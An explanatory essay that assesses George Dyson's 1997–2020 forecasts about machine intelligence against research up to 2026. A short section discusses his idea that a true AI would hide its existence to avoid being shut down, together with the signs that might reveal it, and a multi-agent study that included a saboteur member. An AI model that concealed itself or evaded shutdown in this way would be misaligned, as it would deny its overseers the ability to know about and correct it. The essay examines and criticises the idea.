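# George Dyson's forecasts of machine intelligence, 1997–2020, and how they have held up

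## Who George Dyson is and how his forecasts can be scored

George Dyson (born 1953) is an American historian of technology who has written since the 1990s about where computers came from and what they may become. He works from logbooks, letters, progress reports and interviews with people who were there. He is not an engineer and does not build or test the systems he writes about. His father was the physicist Freeman Dyson and his mother the mathematician Verena Huber-Dyson. He grew up around the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, where the mathematician John von Neumann's group built one of the first modern computers, which began running in 1951. As a young man he moved to British Columbia, where he lived in a treehouse for three years and designed kayaks. He returned to the Institute as a visitor in 2002–03 and spent the year reading its old files.

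Dyson makes three recurring claims about machines: intelligence would grow out of computer networks without anyone designing it, truly intelligent machines would be analog rather than digital, and the people who write the programs would lose control. Most of what he wrote on these points has no date or probability attached, so anyone checking it in December 2026 has to be careful about exactly what he said.

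### From networks to code to analog control

Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) is a history of ideas about machine life and thought. In it, Dyson also proposed that linked computers and their users were forming a collective mind. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, accurately called the book "an argument disguised as an intellectual history", which is much of the reason Dyson's forecasts are hard to score.

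*Turing's Cathedral* (2012) tells how von Neumann's group built the Princeton machine. By then Dyson had shifted his attention from the network to the code running on it. In his talk *A Universe of Self-Replicating Code* (2012), he described "a world increasingly run by self-replicating strings of code", meaning instructions that cause themselves to be copied.

Dyson turned to analog computing in 2019. In his January essay "Childhood's End", quoted in Boing Boing's *George Dyson* (2019), he told readers looking for true intelligence and autonomy in machines that "the domain of analog computing, not digital computing, is the place to look". A month later, in *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) argued that any system simple enough to understand is too simple to be intelligent, and that people should worry less about machine intelligence than about machine control. *Analogia* (2020), subtitled *The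 Emergence of Technology Beyond Programmable Control*, develops that argument across four ages of technology. Kirkus Reviews classed the book, which covers Leibniz, Geronimo and kayaks, as a "tech treatise/memoir".

Dyson expected the change to come first from a network, then from code, and then from systems with no code at all. These positions do not flatly contradict each other, because in 2019 he said the analog systems were forming on top of digital ones. But if one forecast succeeds, that doesn't necessarily mean the others do.

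### The terms

Digital computing uses a program to change discrete symbols, such as bits, step by step, while analog computing works with continuously varying quantities, such as voltage. In *The Third Law*, Dyson illustrates the difference with two ways to find the middle of a road. The digital way is to measure the width in some unit, divide by two and round to the nearest unit. The analog way is to stretch a string across the road and fold it in half, which requires no numbers or rounding.

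Dyson concedes that the boundary between analog and digital is not precise. A tree responds to its surroundings continuously but records its years in separate rings. He stretches "analog" to cover any system whose behaviour lies in its connections and not in written code, so a large network of digital machines can qualify. Others dispute this usage. The Marginalian (2021) instead described digital systems as doing one thing at a time and analog systems as doing everything at once. That is misleading, because the chips that run modern AI are digital and do thousands of operations at once.

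Emergence occurs when a system has abilities that none of its parts has. A brain can understand English, for example, even though no single nerve cell can. Dyson thought all minds arise this way. Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) quotes a passage in which he wrote, "All intelligence is collective".

The AI systems against which his claims now have to be checked are mostly large language models (LLMs), and the way companies make them matters to all three. A company first chooses a neural network, a system of simple linked units, and decides how many units to use and how to connect them. Each link has a weight, a number recording its strength, and a big model has many billions of these. They start out random. Training software then runs text through the network, which gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. If the piece that really came next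 received probability *p*, the error is *L* = −log *p*: close to zero when *p* is close to 1, and large when *p* is small. For each weight *w* the software calculates how *L* would respond to a slight change, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. After training on trillions of pieces of text, and usually a further round of training to follow instructions, the model can hold a conversation or write software. The company runs it on digital chips. Engineers write the training program and choose much of the text, but nobody sets the weights by hand.

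### What Dyson said about forecasting

Dyson has never liked being called a forecaster. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a speech at Wake Forest University, Dyson (2000) said, "I'm not a futurist; I'm a historian." He added that nobody can predict a branching process, and that the best one can do is look back at people who foresaw the present and hope that they saw a little further too. His publisher wanted to subtitle the 1997 book "The Future of Global Intelligence", but he refused, saying it was a history book, and "Future" became "Evolution".

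He then made several forecasts in the same speech. He was sure that within five or six years the students' laptops, then plugged into the wall, would all be wireless. That forecast had a date and was correct. He also noticed that laboratories were selling custom DNA at $1.20 a base. A base carries two bits, so a byte's worth cost $4.80, the same as a byte of computer memory in 1959. Memory had since become nearly five million times cheaper, and he concluded that biology was on the verge of an equally dramatic revolution, adding, "Not to make predictions, but that's my prediction." He habitually forecasts this way, by finding a past moment that resembles the present and expecting a similar sequence of events to follow. The comparison is suggestive, but the matching prices don't show how fast the price of DNA would fall.

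In October 2005 he discussed the problem in public with his father, Freeman, and his sister Esther, a technology investor, at the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking. Kevin Kelly, who was there, summarised the evening in *The Difficulty of Looking Far Ahead* (2005). Freeman said, "The hardest thing to foresee is how long things take", thinking of nuclear power and of a spaceship that never flew. George described a failed forecast of his own. Some thirty years earlier he had looked at islands off the Pacific coast and expected technology to fill them with people. They were still deserted, because people preferred cities. He had misjudged what people would want to do with the technology, rather than the technology itself. He had also noticed that the early native communities he studied gave a person about 12 good friends and 30 acquaintances, and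 that mobile phones held about the same numbers.

### Whose prediction is it?

Because the books are histories, many of their boldest predictions are other people's. Dyson took the title of his 1997 book from an 1863 newspaper letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, who wrote that "day by day we are becoming more subservient" to machines. Dyson's own version in 1997 was milder, more a partnership than a conquest. Salon quoted him describing people and microprocessors as "forming a complex collective organism composed of individual intelligences".

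Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, warned in 1949 of control systems that would escape human control. Dyson retold the warning in *The Third Law* and added that the systems taking over would be analog. He should be scored on that addition. A third predecessor, the British statistician I. J. Good, argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Good therefore deserves the credit for foreseeing machines that design their successors, since Dyson's machines arise through growth and merger rather than design.

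Dyson sometimes reports another person's claim alongside his own. In 2012 he told an interviewer that Butler, in a 1901 draft, had forecast that machines would take over the world through advertising. Dyson then gave his own view that advertising was driving the growth of code in 2012: "I think it's the driver."

John Brockman, the literary agent who published the 1997 excerpts online, added to the confusion by writing in his introduction that Dyson regarded the Web as a "globally networked, electronic, sentient being". Dyson is more careful in the excerpts. He describes the mathematician Nils Barricelli, who bred self-copying numbers on the Princeton computer in 1953, says that software is gaining control over the world around it, and then asks: "Are the predictions of Samuel Butler and Nils Barricelli turning out to be correct?" Because a question can't be wrong, it isn't scored as a forecast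 here. A prediction counts as Dyson's only if he asserted it himself, or if someone who heard him reported that he did.

### How the scoring works

Each claim appears first in Dyson's own words, or in the closest report of them, followed by an assessment of whether any event could have shown it false. At Wake Forest he said that real intelligence is a "diffuse, indefinable thing". That claim is too vague to score, because no event could settle a claim about something nobody can define. In the same passage, though, he described the classic aim of AI as a machine that sits on a desk, understands our jokes and is obviously intelligent, and said, "I have grave doubts that I will ever live to see that." This claim can be scored because it names a recognisable event and a deadline, his own lifetime. Dyson is 73, and any laptop can now reach a language model that explains jokes, writes software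 and handles most conversations well. His doubt has not been borne out, unless one insists that the hardware itself must sit on the desk rather than in a data centre.

Many of his claims fall between these two, describing something recognisable but giving no date. A claim that something will happen "eventually" cannot be refuted, but it is possible to check whether it has happened by December 2026. "Not borne out" means only that it had not happened by then.

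A claim that passes gets two verdicts, one on the outcome and one on the mechanism by which Dyson expected it to come about. Each verdict is borne out, partly borne out or not borne out. For example, an 1880 prediction that people would cross the Atlantic by air in machines with flapping wings would be borne out on the outcome but not on the mechanism. Where Dyson predicted an outcome without saying how it would come about, only the mechanism is too vague to score.

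### A trial run: controlling the weather

In a January 2004 Long Now talk, *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Dyson, 2004), Dyson described the early weather forecasting done on the Princeton computer. The talk reused the title of the Wake Forest speech. According to a summary by Stewart Brand, the foundation's co-founder, von Neumann "assumed we would eventually use [computers] to control the weather", and Dyson shared the assumption. This is weaker evidence than a text by Dyson because the wording is Brand's. The forecast can still serve as a trial case, because people would notice if it came true.

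It has not happened. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, reviewed the evidence up to June 2024 and concluded that weather systems contain far too much energy for anyone to create rain clouds, redirect moist winds or eliminate severe storms (WMO 2025). It also found no generally accepted evidence that people can modify a hurricane. Seeding, which means releasing particles around which water freezes or gathers, has modest effects. It can clear some kinds of fog and draw extra snow from winter clouds over mountains. National Geographic's *Can This Army of Drones Solve the West's Water Crisis?* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which 24 minutes of seeding yielded over 89 million gallons of water, which Katja Friedrich, one of the scientists who ran it, said was less than they had hoped for. An Idaho power company that seeds every winter estimates its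 average gain at about 10 percent. Seeding began in the 1940s, before the Princeton computer was running, so its limited success owes little to the machines von Neumann had in mind.

One serious proposal for getting round the energy problem relies on computers and on the chaos of the atmosphere, in which two nearly identical states soon drift far apart. This limits prediction, but Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, want to use it to change the weather with small disturbances. They calculate where and when small differences grow fastest, introduce a disturbance at that point, and use Aurora, a deep-learning weather model, to predict what follows. In highly simplified models of the atmosphere, the disturbances they needed stayed below 2 percent of the system's energy. Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land* reports that in a simulation of Hurricane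 Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey in 2012, a disturbance one week before landfall moved the storm's track by roughly 200 miles.

All of this was simulated on a computer, and Huang and colleagues themselves write that "control of extreme weather eludes us". Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Gizmodo that the diverted Sandy still came dangerously close to Nantucket. He also named what looks like the main obstacle. Chaos reduces the energy needed to divert a storm, but a smaller push has to come earlier, when it is harder to predict where the storm will end up.

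The verdict on the outcome is therefore "not borne out", since a tenth more snow on some mountains in Idaho falls far short of controlling the weather. The mechanism is too vague to score, because "use them" would cover both a computer that plans seeding flights and one that steers hurricanes. The verdict on the outcome could change. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Moonshot Goal 8* sets a target of controlling typhoons and extreme rain by 2050, with a computer demonstration and experiments to verify the methods by 2030. According to AlphaGalileo's *International Symposium for Moonshot Goal 8*, a notice for a 2025 meeting, the researchers had altered heavy rainfall in simulations and were preparing to try it outdoors.

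## Intelligence growing out of computer networks

### Code that copies, spreads and merges

Dyson's 1997 book describes how a mind could form on a network without a designer. The process starts when people copy software they find useful from machine to machine, which Dyson counted as the software reproducing. In the 1970s, such software spread as fast as people swapped floppy disks. By 1997, the internet allowed a successful program to run in millions of places at once.

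In Dyson's account, pieces of code then merge. He borrowed this step from symbiogenesis, the theory that complex organisms originated when simpler ones joined. He supported it with an argument about probability, that a writer who combines words will reach a sensible sentence far sooner than one who combines letters. Single instructions had already joined into subroutines and subroutines into programs, and he expected programs to join across the network into "multicellular digital organisms". But in 1998 he called the comparison with biology "highly tenuous" and saw the beginnings of something only "in a faintly metazoan sense" (a metazoan is an animal with many cells).

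The last step is a collective mind that includes people. Dyson told Salon that the Net "wouldn't function for a minute" without the people sitting at their desks. This mind would arise unplanned, through "the accumulation of random bits of wisdom through the power of small mistakes".

Dyson himself raised the objection that people design software, whereas organisms evolve. He answered that software corresponds to DNA, not to a whole organism, and that DNA also depends on a host to copy it. This explains how code can count as reproducing when people do the copying, but not why changes that programmers make on purpose should work like random mutations.

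Dyson held to the idea for years. At Wake Forest in 2000, he said that artificial intelligence, when it came, would have "evolved by natural processes not by some engineer programming the whole thing". In his 2004 Long Now talk, he said that computation was still parasitic on people but was probably becoming part of life, and closed with "the great collective organism we're becoming part of". In 2012 he allowed that digital organisms might not exist yet, but he called them "inevitable" provided that the system kept running.

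### What the first reviewers found missing

Early reviewers admired the book's history but had trouble finding its forecast. Mateosian (1997), reviewing *Darwin among the Machines* in the magazine IEEE Micro, wrote that "Dyson makes no predictions" and was unsure whether the book had an identifiable thesis. Suber found one, that a global collective intelligence was emerging, but complained that Dyson had left it "impressionistic". The argument appears in short reflections at the ends of chapters and has little connection to the evidence in those chapters.

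Suber's complaint still applies to the "great collective organism". Both the outcome and the mechanism Dyson forecast are too vague to score. He never said what such an organism would do that a busy network of people and computers doesn't already do, so no event could show that it had failed to form.

Suber also noticed that Dyson ignored stand-alone AI that might pass a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He meant this as praise, because he found Dyson's partnership of people and machines more interesting than the usual science fiction. This now looks like the book's largest omission, because a chatbot is much closer to the machine Dyson left out than to the one he described.

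### Barricelli's numbers

Dyson's best evidence that code could evolve by merging was Nils Barricelli's work on the Princeton computer, which had five kilobytes of memory and often failed. In April 1953 an engineer wrote in the logbook, "Dr. Barricelli claims machine is wrong; code is right," an entry Dyson read out at Wake Forest.

Barricelli set up a ring of 512 cells, each either empty or holding an 8-bit number, and chose the starting numbers by drawing playing cards from a shuffled deck. In each generation the program moved the numbers to new cells, following a rule based on the positions and values of certain numbers. He designed this rule so that a number could reproduce only if different numbers were present, which made them depend on each other. Another rule determined what happened when different numbers landed in the same cell.

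According to Dyson, groups of numbers soon formed that copied themselves together and could repair themselves after Barricelli deleted some of their digits. Single numbers also appeared as parasites, multiplying so fast that they overwhelmed the larger groups until he limited them to reproducing at most once per generation. Within a few hundred generations, one variety would fill the whole ring and evolution would stop. Barricelli restarted it by running several rings under slightly different rules and swapping stretches of 50 to 100 numbers between them. Most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing between groups, and few came from mutation, which is why Dyson thought merging mattered so much.

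Barricelli wrote the copying rule himself, so his experiment could not show that copying would arise on its own. He also recognised that his numbers would never be more than numbers unless they did something, so he translated them into moves in Tac-Tix, a game on a six-by-six board, and let the better players reproduce. In 1963, on a large computer in Manchester, they briefly played as well as a human beginner does in the first few games, then stopped improving. He blamed limited computer time and the limit on how many instructions they could use.

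In 2012 Dyson nevertheless called the 1953 experiment "a tremendous success", because he had seen a powerful server at the Institute used only to keep out self-replicating code. This argument is weak because people write computer viruses, while Barricelli was looking for organisms that nobody had written.

### Replicators from random code

A Google team led by Blaise Agüera y Arcas has since run a better test, without a built-in copying rule. He told the physicist Sean Carroll in *Blaise Agüera y Arcas on the Emergence of Replication and Computation* that he wanted to start with "as few givens as possible".

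For *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. They used a tiny programming language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so most of each string did nothing. In every round the computer picked pairs of strings, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and cut it in two again. The experiment had no rule for rewarding some strings over others.

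To detect a takeover by self-copying programs, the team measured

*C* = *H* − *K*/*n*

where *H* is the unpredictability of the individual bytes, *n* is the length of all the strings together, and *K* is the length of the shortest description of them, which the team estimated by compressing the data. Random bytes hardly compress, so *C* starts near zero. When copies of one program fill the memory, the data compress very well and *C* jumps.

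Replicators took over in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. They were rarely there from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 shorter runs showed a takeover within 128 rounds. Random mutation was not necessary, since about half the runs still produced a takeover when the team turned it off and fixed the pattern of pairings. The programming language mattered a great deal. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, no replicators arose even after billions of executions, perhaps because the shortest one the team could write by hand was 60 bytes long.

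The team concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs interacted and rewrote themselves. Two years later some of the same researchers weakened that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that could spot a replicator when it first appeared. On average, the interacting programs produced one after about 5 million programs were tested. Purely random strings took 29 million, but random strings in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Knierim and colleagues also blocked mergers, in which a program copies together bytes that had not travelled together before. Replicators still appeared, but they no longer took over. Dyson expected merging to produce the new forms, but in this system, at least, it helps replicators spread and isn't needed to create them.

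Self-copying alone is also far from intelligence. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, therefore gave random programs polynomials to calculate. They divided 524,288 programs into 32 populations, each with its own polynomial. A program that calculated correctly was more likely to meet another program and so had more chances to copy itself, but it had to evolve the ability to copy. Some programs came to do both. Populations consistently failed at the harder polynomials when isolated, and succeeded reliably only when their programs occasionally met partners from other populations, much as Barricelli's rings had needed their swaps.

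These experiments make the first of Dyson's steps more believable than it was in 1997, because they show that copying can start from noise. But the researchers set the problems and the rewards, and the programs never left the simulation. The digital organisms Dyson called inevitable in 2012 would have to live and spread on the network itself. Computer viruses don't count, because he knew about them and still said the organisms might not exist yet. The outcome he forecast has not been borne out, and the mechanism he proposed is too vague to score because his only condition was that the system keep going.

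### How machine intelligence actually arrived

Companies designed large language models and trained them in their own data centres. The models did not arise from a population of programs that moved around the internet and merged until it could hold a conversation, so machine intelligence did not arrive by the mechanism Dyson described in 1997.

The looser wording from Wake Forest holds up better. Dyson was right that no engineer would program the whole thing, because nobody writes a model's abilities line by line. He was wrong about "natural processes". Training does improve a model through a great many small mistakes, as his 1997 phrase suggests, but the software calculates each correction, whereas evolution depends on chance improvements. The 2000 claim was right that artificial intelligence would come and partly right about the mechanism.

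People on the network also contributed more than the companies' role suggests, because the models learned from what hundreds of millions of people had written, much of it online and for other purposes. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call every parameter of a model "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". In that sense the intelligence did come from a collective that included people, as Dyson said it would, although companies turned their writing into models.

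### Books for an AI to read

Dyson came across an early sign of this in October 2005, when some Google engineers invited him to speak. *Turing's Cathedral* (Dyson, 2005), an essay that shares its title with his later book, quotes one of his hosts on the company's book-scanning project: "We are scanning them to be read by an AI."

Twenty years later, in its *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in Bartz v. Anthropic, the US District Court for the Northern District of California described a company doing just that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to believe that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-class language model. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". It spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Contractors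 cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper, and engineers picked out subsets for training. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. The judge ruled that the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build its library from pirated copies.

The host's remark has therefore come true for a different company, but the ruling doesn't show what Google did with its own scans. Most of the credit belongs to the host, though Dyson deserves some for seeing that the remark mattered and printing it in 2005. The episode also counts against Dyson's mechanism, because the company was following a plan when it bought millions of books and paid people to cut them up.

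In the same essay, Dyson made his own forecast that once search engines had mapped the digital universe, it would be "colonized by codes that will start doing things with the results". AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out tasks, now routinely search the web and act on what they find. Dyson was right about the outcome, but he expected the change to begin with very simple code, on the level of single molecules in a cell. The agents instead run on some of the largest programs ever trained.

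### Intelligence from many agents

Agents also provide the best current case for a collective route to machine intelligence. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and delegates to three others. One searches for news and company filings, one extracts the figures and one writes code to analyse the trends. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, expect cost to favour such systems because a cheap specialist is often good enough. They think such a system could form without a central coordinator and hire people for narrow jobs.

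This is close to what Dyson described in 1997, except that companies have already trained the parts. It is still a hypothesis, and one argument for it has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Models have since learned to complete much longer tasks, which reduces the need to combine them in a patchwork.

Evans and colleagues go further and argue that intelligence has always been collective. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so in that sense the whole system was more intelligent than he was. They also report that models trained to reason at length began to produce debates between different points of view without being trained to, and that these debates help explain the models' accuracy. This is good evidence for Dyson's claim that all intelligence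 is collective, but weaker evidence for his idea that intelligence would grow out of computer networks, because the debate takes place inside one model.

Evans and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of agents meeting each other in the open. *Autoreflection* (2026), which studies the site's posts, dates its launch to 28 January 2026 and calls the posts "a uniquely messy corpus". This messiness makes them weak evidence of how a society of machines would behave.

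Controlled tests are more informative, and so far they are discouraging for groups that organise themselves. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put language models in teams of four, let them discuss a problem for four rounds and took a majority vote. They then compared the team with its best member:

gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

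If the best member scores 80 and the team scores 60, the team falls short by 25 percent. On five sets of difficult questions, the gaps ranged from 6.3 to 41.1 percent. Telling the team which member was the expert did not close the gaps, although human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. This tendency to compromise also meant that a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

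Pappu and colleagues tested discussion, though, whereas the patchwork argument relies on dividing up work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds it mixed. Teams tend to help when agents can work on separate parts of a job at the same time, but can do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the last. Connecting more agents therefore does not reliably produce a more capable system, and Dyson says little about how the work would be divided.

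### The AI that keeps quiet

At the end of the 2005 essay, Dyson asked what sign of its existence a true AI might give. "Certainly not any explicit revelation," he answered, since that might start a movement to shut it down. By this reasoning, any AI intelligent enough to matter would also be able to hide.

It is tempting to treat the lack of any announcement as support for this idea, but it can't be. Call the lack of an announcement "silence". By Bayes' rule, the odds that a hidden AI exists, once we have observed silence, are

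new odds = old odds × P(silence if a hidden AI exists) / P(silence if none exists)

If no hidden AI exists, silence is certain, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. The top is the probability of silence if one does exist, which cannot be more than 1. Silence therefore cannot raise the odds that a hidden AI exists. It leaves them unchanged if such an AI would be certain to keep quiet, and lowers them if it might have revealed itself.

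Dyson did suggest some signs of a hidden AI: unexplained wealth, high demand for data and processing power, an attempt to secure an uninterrupted power supply and, above all, a circle of cheerful, well-fed people around the machine. AI companies now show most of these signs, but they would do so even without a hidden AI, because they are rich businesses that need data and electricity to train models. The signs therefore do not show whether a hidden AI exists. Dyson himself called the idea "a non-testable hypothesis, for now", and it remains too vague to score.

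Even if it did not hide, a collective intelligence might go unnoticed because nobody was measuring the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. Unlike Dyson's signs, these would be hard to explain by a company's ordinary demand for data and power.

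## Thinking machines as analog computers

Ten years after his essay on a hidden AI, Dyson (2015) repeated in *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* that a real AI would be intelligent enough not to reveal itself. He now added that machines that think for themselves "are more likely to be analog than digital".

### Two versions of the claim

The strong version is about hardware. In a talk, *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson (2019) said that a humanlike robot such as Adam, imagined by the novelist Ian McEwan, would arrive only "when the machines move to the other side, to the continuous side". In *The Third Law*, he suggested that the hardware might come from neuromorphic chips, whose circuits work like nerve cells. Most neural networks had been simulations on digital computers, but drones, self-driving cars and mobile phones were spurring the development of these chips,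 which would be "actual neural networks, rather than simulations of neural networks". He wrote that the change was starting, but did not say outright that the chips would replace simulation.

In the weak version, the hardware can stay digital. In 2015 Dyson added that thinking machines might be "analog devices running as higher-level processes on a substrate of digital components". He was thinking of vacuum tubes, which amplify a continuously varying current but which engineers in the 1940s used as on-off switches to build digital computers. Dyson believed the reverse was now happening, with large networks handling streams of bits in bulk, much as a tube handles electrons, so that no single bit matters much.

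### Noise and the string

Dyson's method of finding the middle of a road by folding a string shows why continuous quantities appealed to him, since the string has no smallest unit. But a real string's precision is limited because it stretches and the fold has some thickness. If the road is eight metres wide and the fold can land anywhere within a one-millimetre band, the string can distinguish about 8,000 positions. A 13-bit number can distinguish 8,192 (2<sup>13</sup>).

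In the 2019 talk, Dyson claimed far more for analog machines. He argued that a line contains infinitely many points, as does any piece cut from it, so even the smallest analog system "has the full power of the continuum". Danny Hillis, a computer designer, asked whether he was making too much of the distinction between continuous and discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson replied, though he kept defending the distinction. Hillis responded to the argument about the line that cutting an analog signal in half doubles the noise relative to the signal.

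The physicist Seth Lloyd said that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had resolved the question in the 1940s. Shannon's formula gives the highest rate at which a noisy continuous channel can carry information reliably:

*C* = *B* log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the range of frequencies the channel can carry, in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. With *B* = 1,000 hertz and *S*/*N* = 1,023,

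*C* = 1,000 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,024) = 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 bits per second

A channel of this width can carry about 2,000 independent values a second. At this noise level each value carries 5 bits, as if the receiver could tell 32 levels apart. Raising *S*/*N* to 4,095 takes about four times the signal power but increases the rate by only a fifth, to 12,000 bits a second. The rate would be infinite only if there were no noise.

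Neil Gershenfeld, another physicist, argued that a more precise signal takes more power. The size of the signal's fluctuations multiplied by the power the system consumes is constant, so halving the fluctuations doubles the power. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths gave an example from language. In an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues, people tried to reproduce sounds that others had made on a slide whistle, which can play any pitch. As the sounds passed from person to person, they quickly turned into distinct, repeated elements. Noise seems to push anything that has to be copied towards discrete forms, and Dyson himself often pointed out that genes are digital.

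Hillis agreed that engineers had overused digital methods and that analog ones might do some jobs better with less power, but he called this a point about engineering, with "nothing fundamental about computation". That removes Dyson's theoretical reason for expecting intelligence to need continuous hardware, and leaves efficiency as the main argument for using it.

Hillis also complained that "analog" was being used for several separate ideas. It can mean that a machine uses continuous quantities, that its structure resembles the thing it computes (as a map resembles a landscape), or that its procedure is built into its structure rather than stored as a program. Dyson moved between these meanings. When the others pressed him about noise, he replied that nervous systems have no programming, which is true but doesn't answer their objection.

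### The chips that run today's models

The strong version has failed so far. The leading AI models run on digital chips. NVIDIA, the largest supplier of these chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that, more than double the figure a year earlier.

Simulated neural networks, which Dyson had set aside as not the real thing, are also the approach that succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on them, described their progress to Mounk in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*. By the early 1990s such networks could read the amounts on about a tenth of the cheques in North America, but they could not reliably recognise a bird, which might be a distant seagull or an ostrich close up. Hinton said they mainly needed about a million times as much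 data and computing power. The data came from the web, and the computing power from graphics chips, particularly Nvidia's. Researchers got much further by simulating on a larger scale, without changing to a different kind of hardware.

The verdict on the strong version is "not borne out" for both the outcome and the mechanism. Dyson could reply that language models only do what he called "ever-more-clever things" and don't really think. The science writer Highfield (2026) similarly argues in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* that seeming like a mind differs from having one, and that digital machines may be unable to reproduce everything a brain does. The example of chaos is weaker than it looks, because although a digital computer's rounding errors grow in a chaotic system, noise in an analog machine grows in the same way. The argument is also mainly about consciousness.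 If "true" intelligence requires consciousness, no achievement by a digital machine could count against Dyson, so the verdict here rests on what machines can do.

### Analog hardware in 2026

Engineers still want analog chips because digital ones spend a lot of energy moving weights from memory to the processor. An analog chip can do the calculation inside the memory. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a memory cell, meaning how easily current flows through it. When the chip applies a voltage to the cell, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents from many cells add up on a shared wire:

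*I*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *G*<sub>ij</sub> *V*<sub>i</sub>

*V*<sub>i</sub> is the voltage on row *i*, *G*<sub>ij</sub> is the conductance of the cell where row *i* meets column *j*, and *I*<sub>j</sub> is the total current in that column. The circuit therefore physically performs the multiplication and addition that make up most of a neural network's computation.

One of the most advanced examples comes from IBM and the memory maker Micron. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a digital logic chip to flash memory and fitted 4.8 million weights into each square millimetre, over ten times as many as the densest earlier chip in their comparison. They tested it with an image-recognition network of 11 million weights, using the chip for the multiplications and software for everything else. On a test with 10 kinds of object, accuracy was 95.96 percent, against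 96.39 percent for the same network run entirely in software. With 100 kinds of object, the drop was larger, from 79.8 percent in software to 76.57 percent with the chip.

The chip multiplied only about as precisely as a digital chip would with weights of 3 to 4 bits, and it was no more energy-efficient than earlier analog chips. Hinton estimates that the largest language models have about a trillion connections, and at this chip's density a trillion weights would cover nearly three standard 300-millimetre silicon wafers. The chip is also only partly analog. Narayanan and colleagues set each memory cell to one of 16 levels, fed in digital numbers and converted the output currents back into digital numbers. Dyson expected analog systems to form on top of digital ones, but here the analog part is a component inside a digital machine.

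Analog chips of this kind also depend on digital processors to train the networks they run, according to *Update Disturbance‐Resilient Analog ReRAM Crossbar Arrays for In‐Memory Deep Learning Accelerators*. The paper reports that engineers expect advanced analog chips to run trained networks with 140 times the energy efficiency of digital systems. Moving a trained language model onto analog hardware remains a research problem. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) proposes a way to do it without retraining the whole model.

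Neuromorphic chips have made some progress with language, but this supports Dyson less than it might seem. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. They estimated that it would produce 41.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, compared with about 15 for models of similar size on a small Nvidia processor, and use a little over half as much energy per token. These estimates are preliminary, and the model is very small. Loihi 2 is also fully digital. *Neuromorphic algorithms for brain implants* traces the field back to the analog chips that the engineer Carver Mead built in the late 1980s, and notes that "neuromorphic" now covers digital designs as well, so even if neuromorphic chips replaced conventional ones, the machines might still not be analog.

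### Hinton on identical copies

Hinton offers copying as a reason to think that digital hardware is better for intelligence, not just more developed. He held a view close to Dyson's until he thought about copying. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* quotes him as saying he had always believed that making digital AI more like the brain would make it smarter.

A company can run many copies of a digital model on different machines and give each copy different data. Each copy works out how it would like to change its weights, and then all of them make the average change:

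*w* ← *w* − η (*g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *g*<sub>n</sub>)/*n*

Here *g*<sub>i</sub> is the slope of the error, ∂*L*/∂*w*, that copy *i* calculated from its own data, *n* is the number of copies, and η is the step size. After the update, every copy has learned from all the copies' data. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

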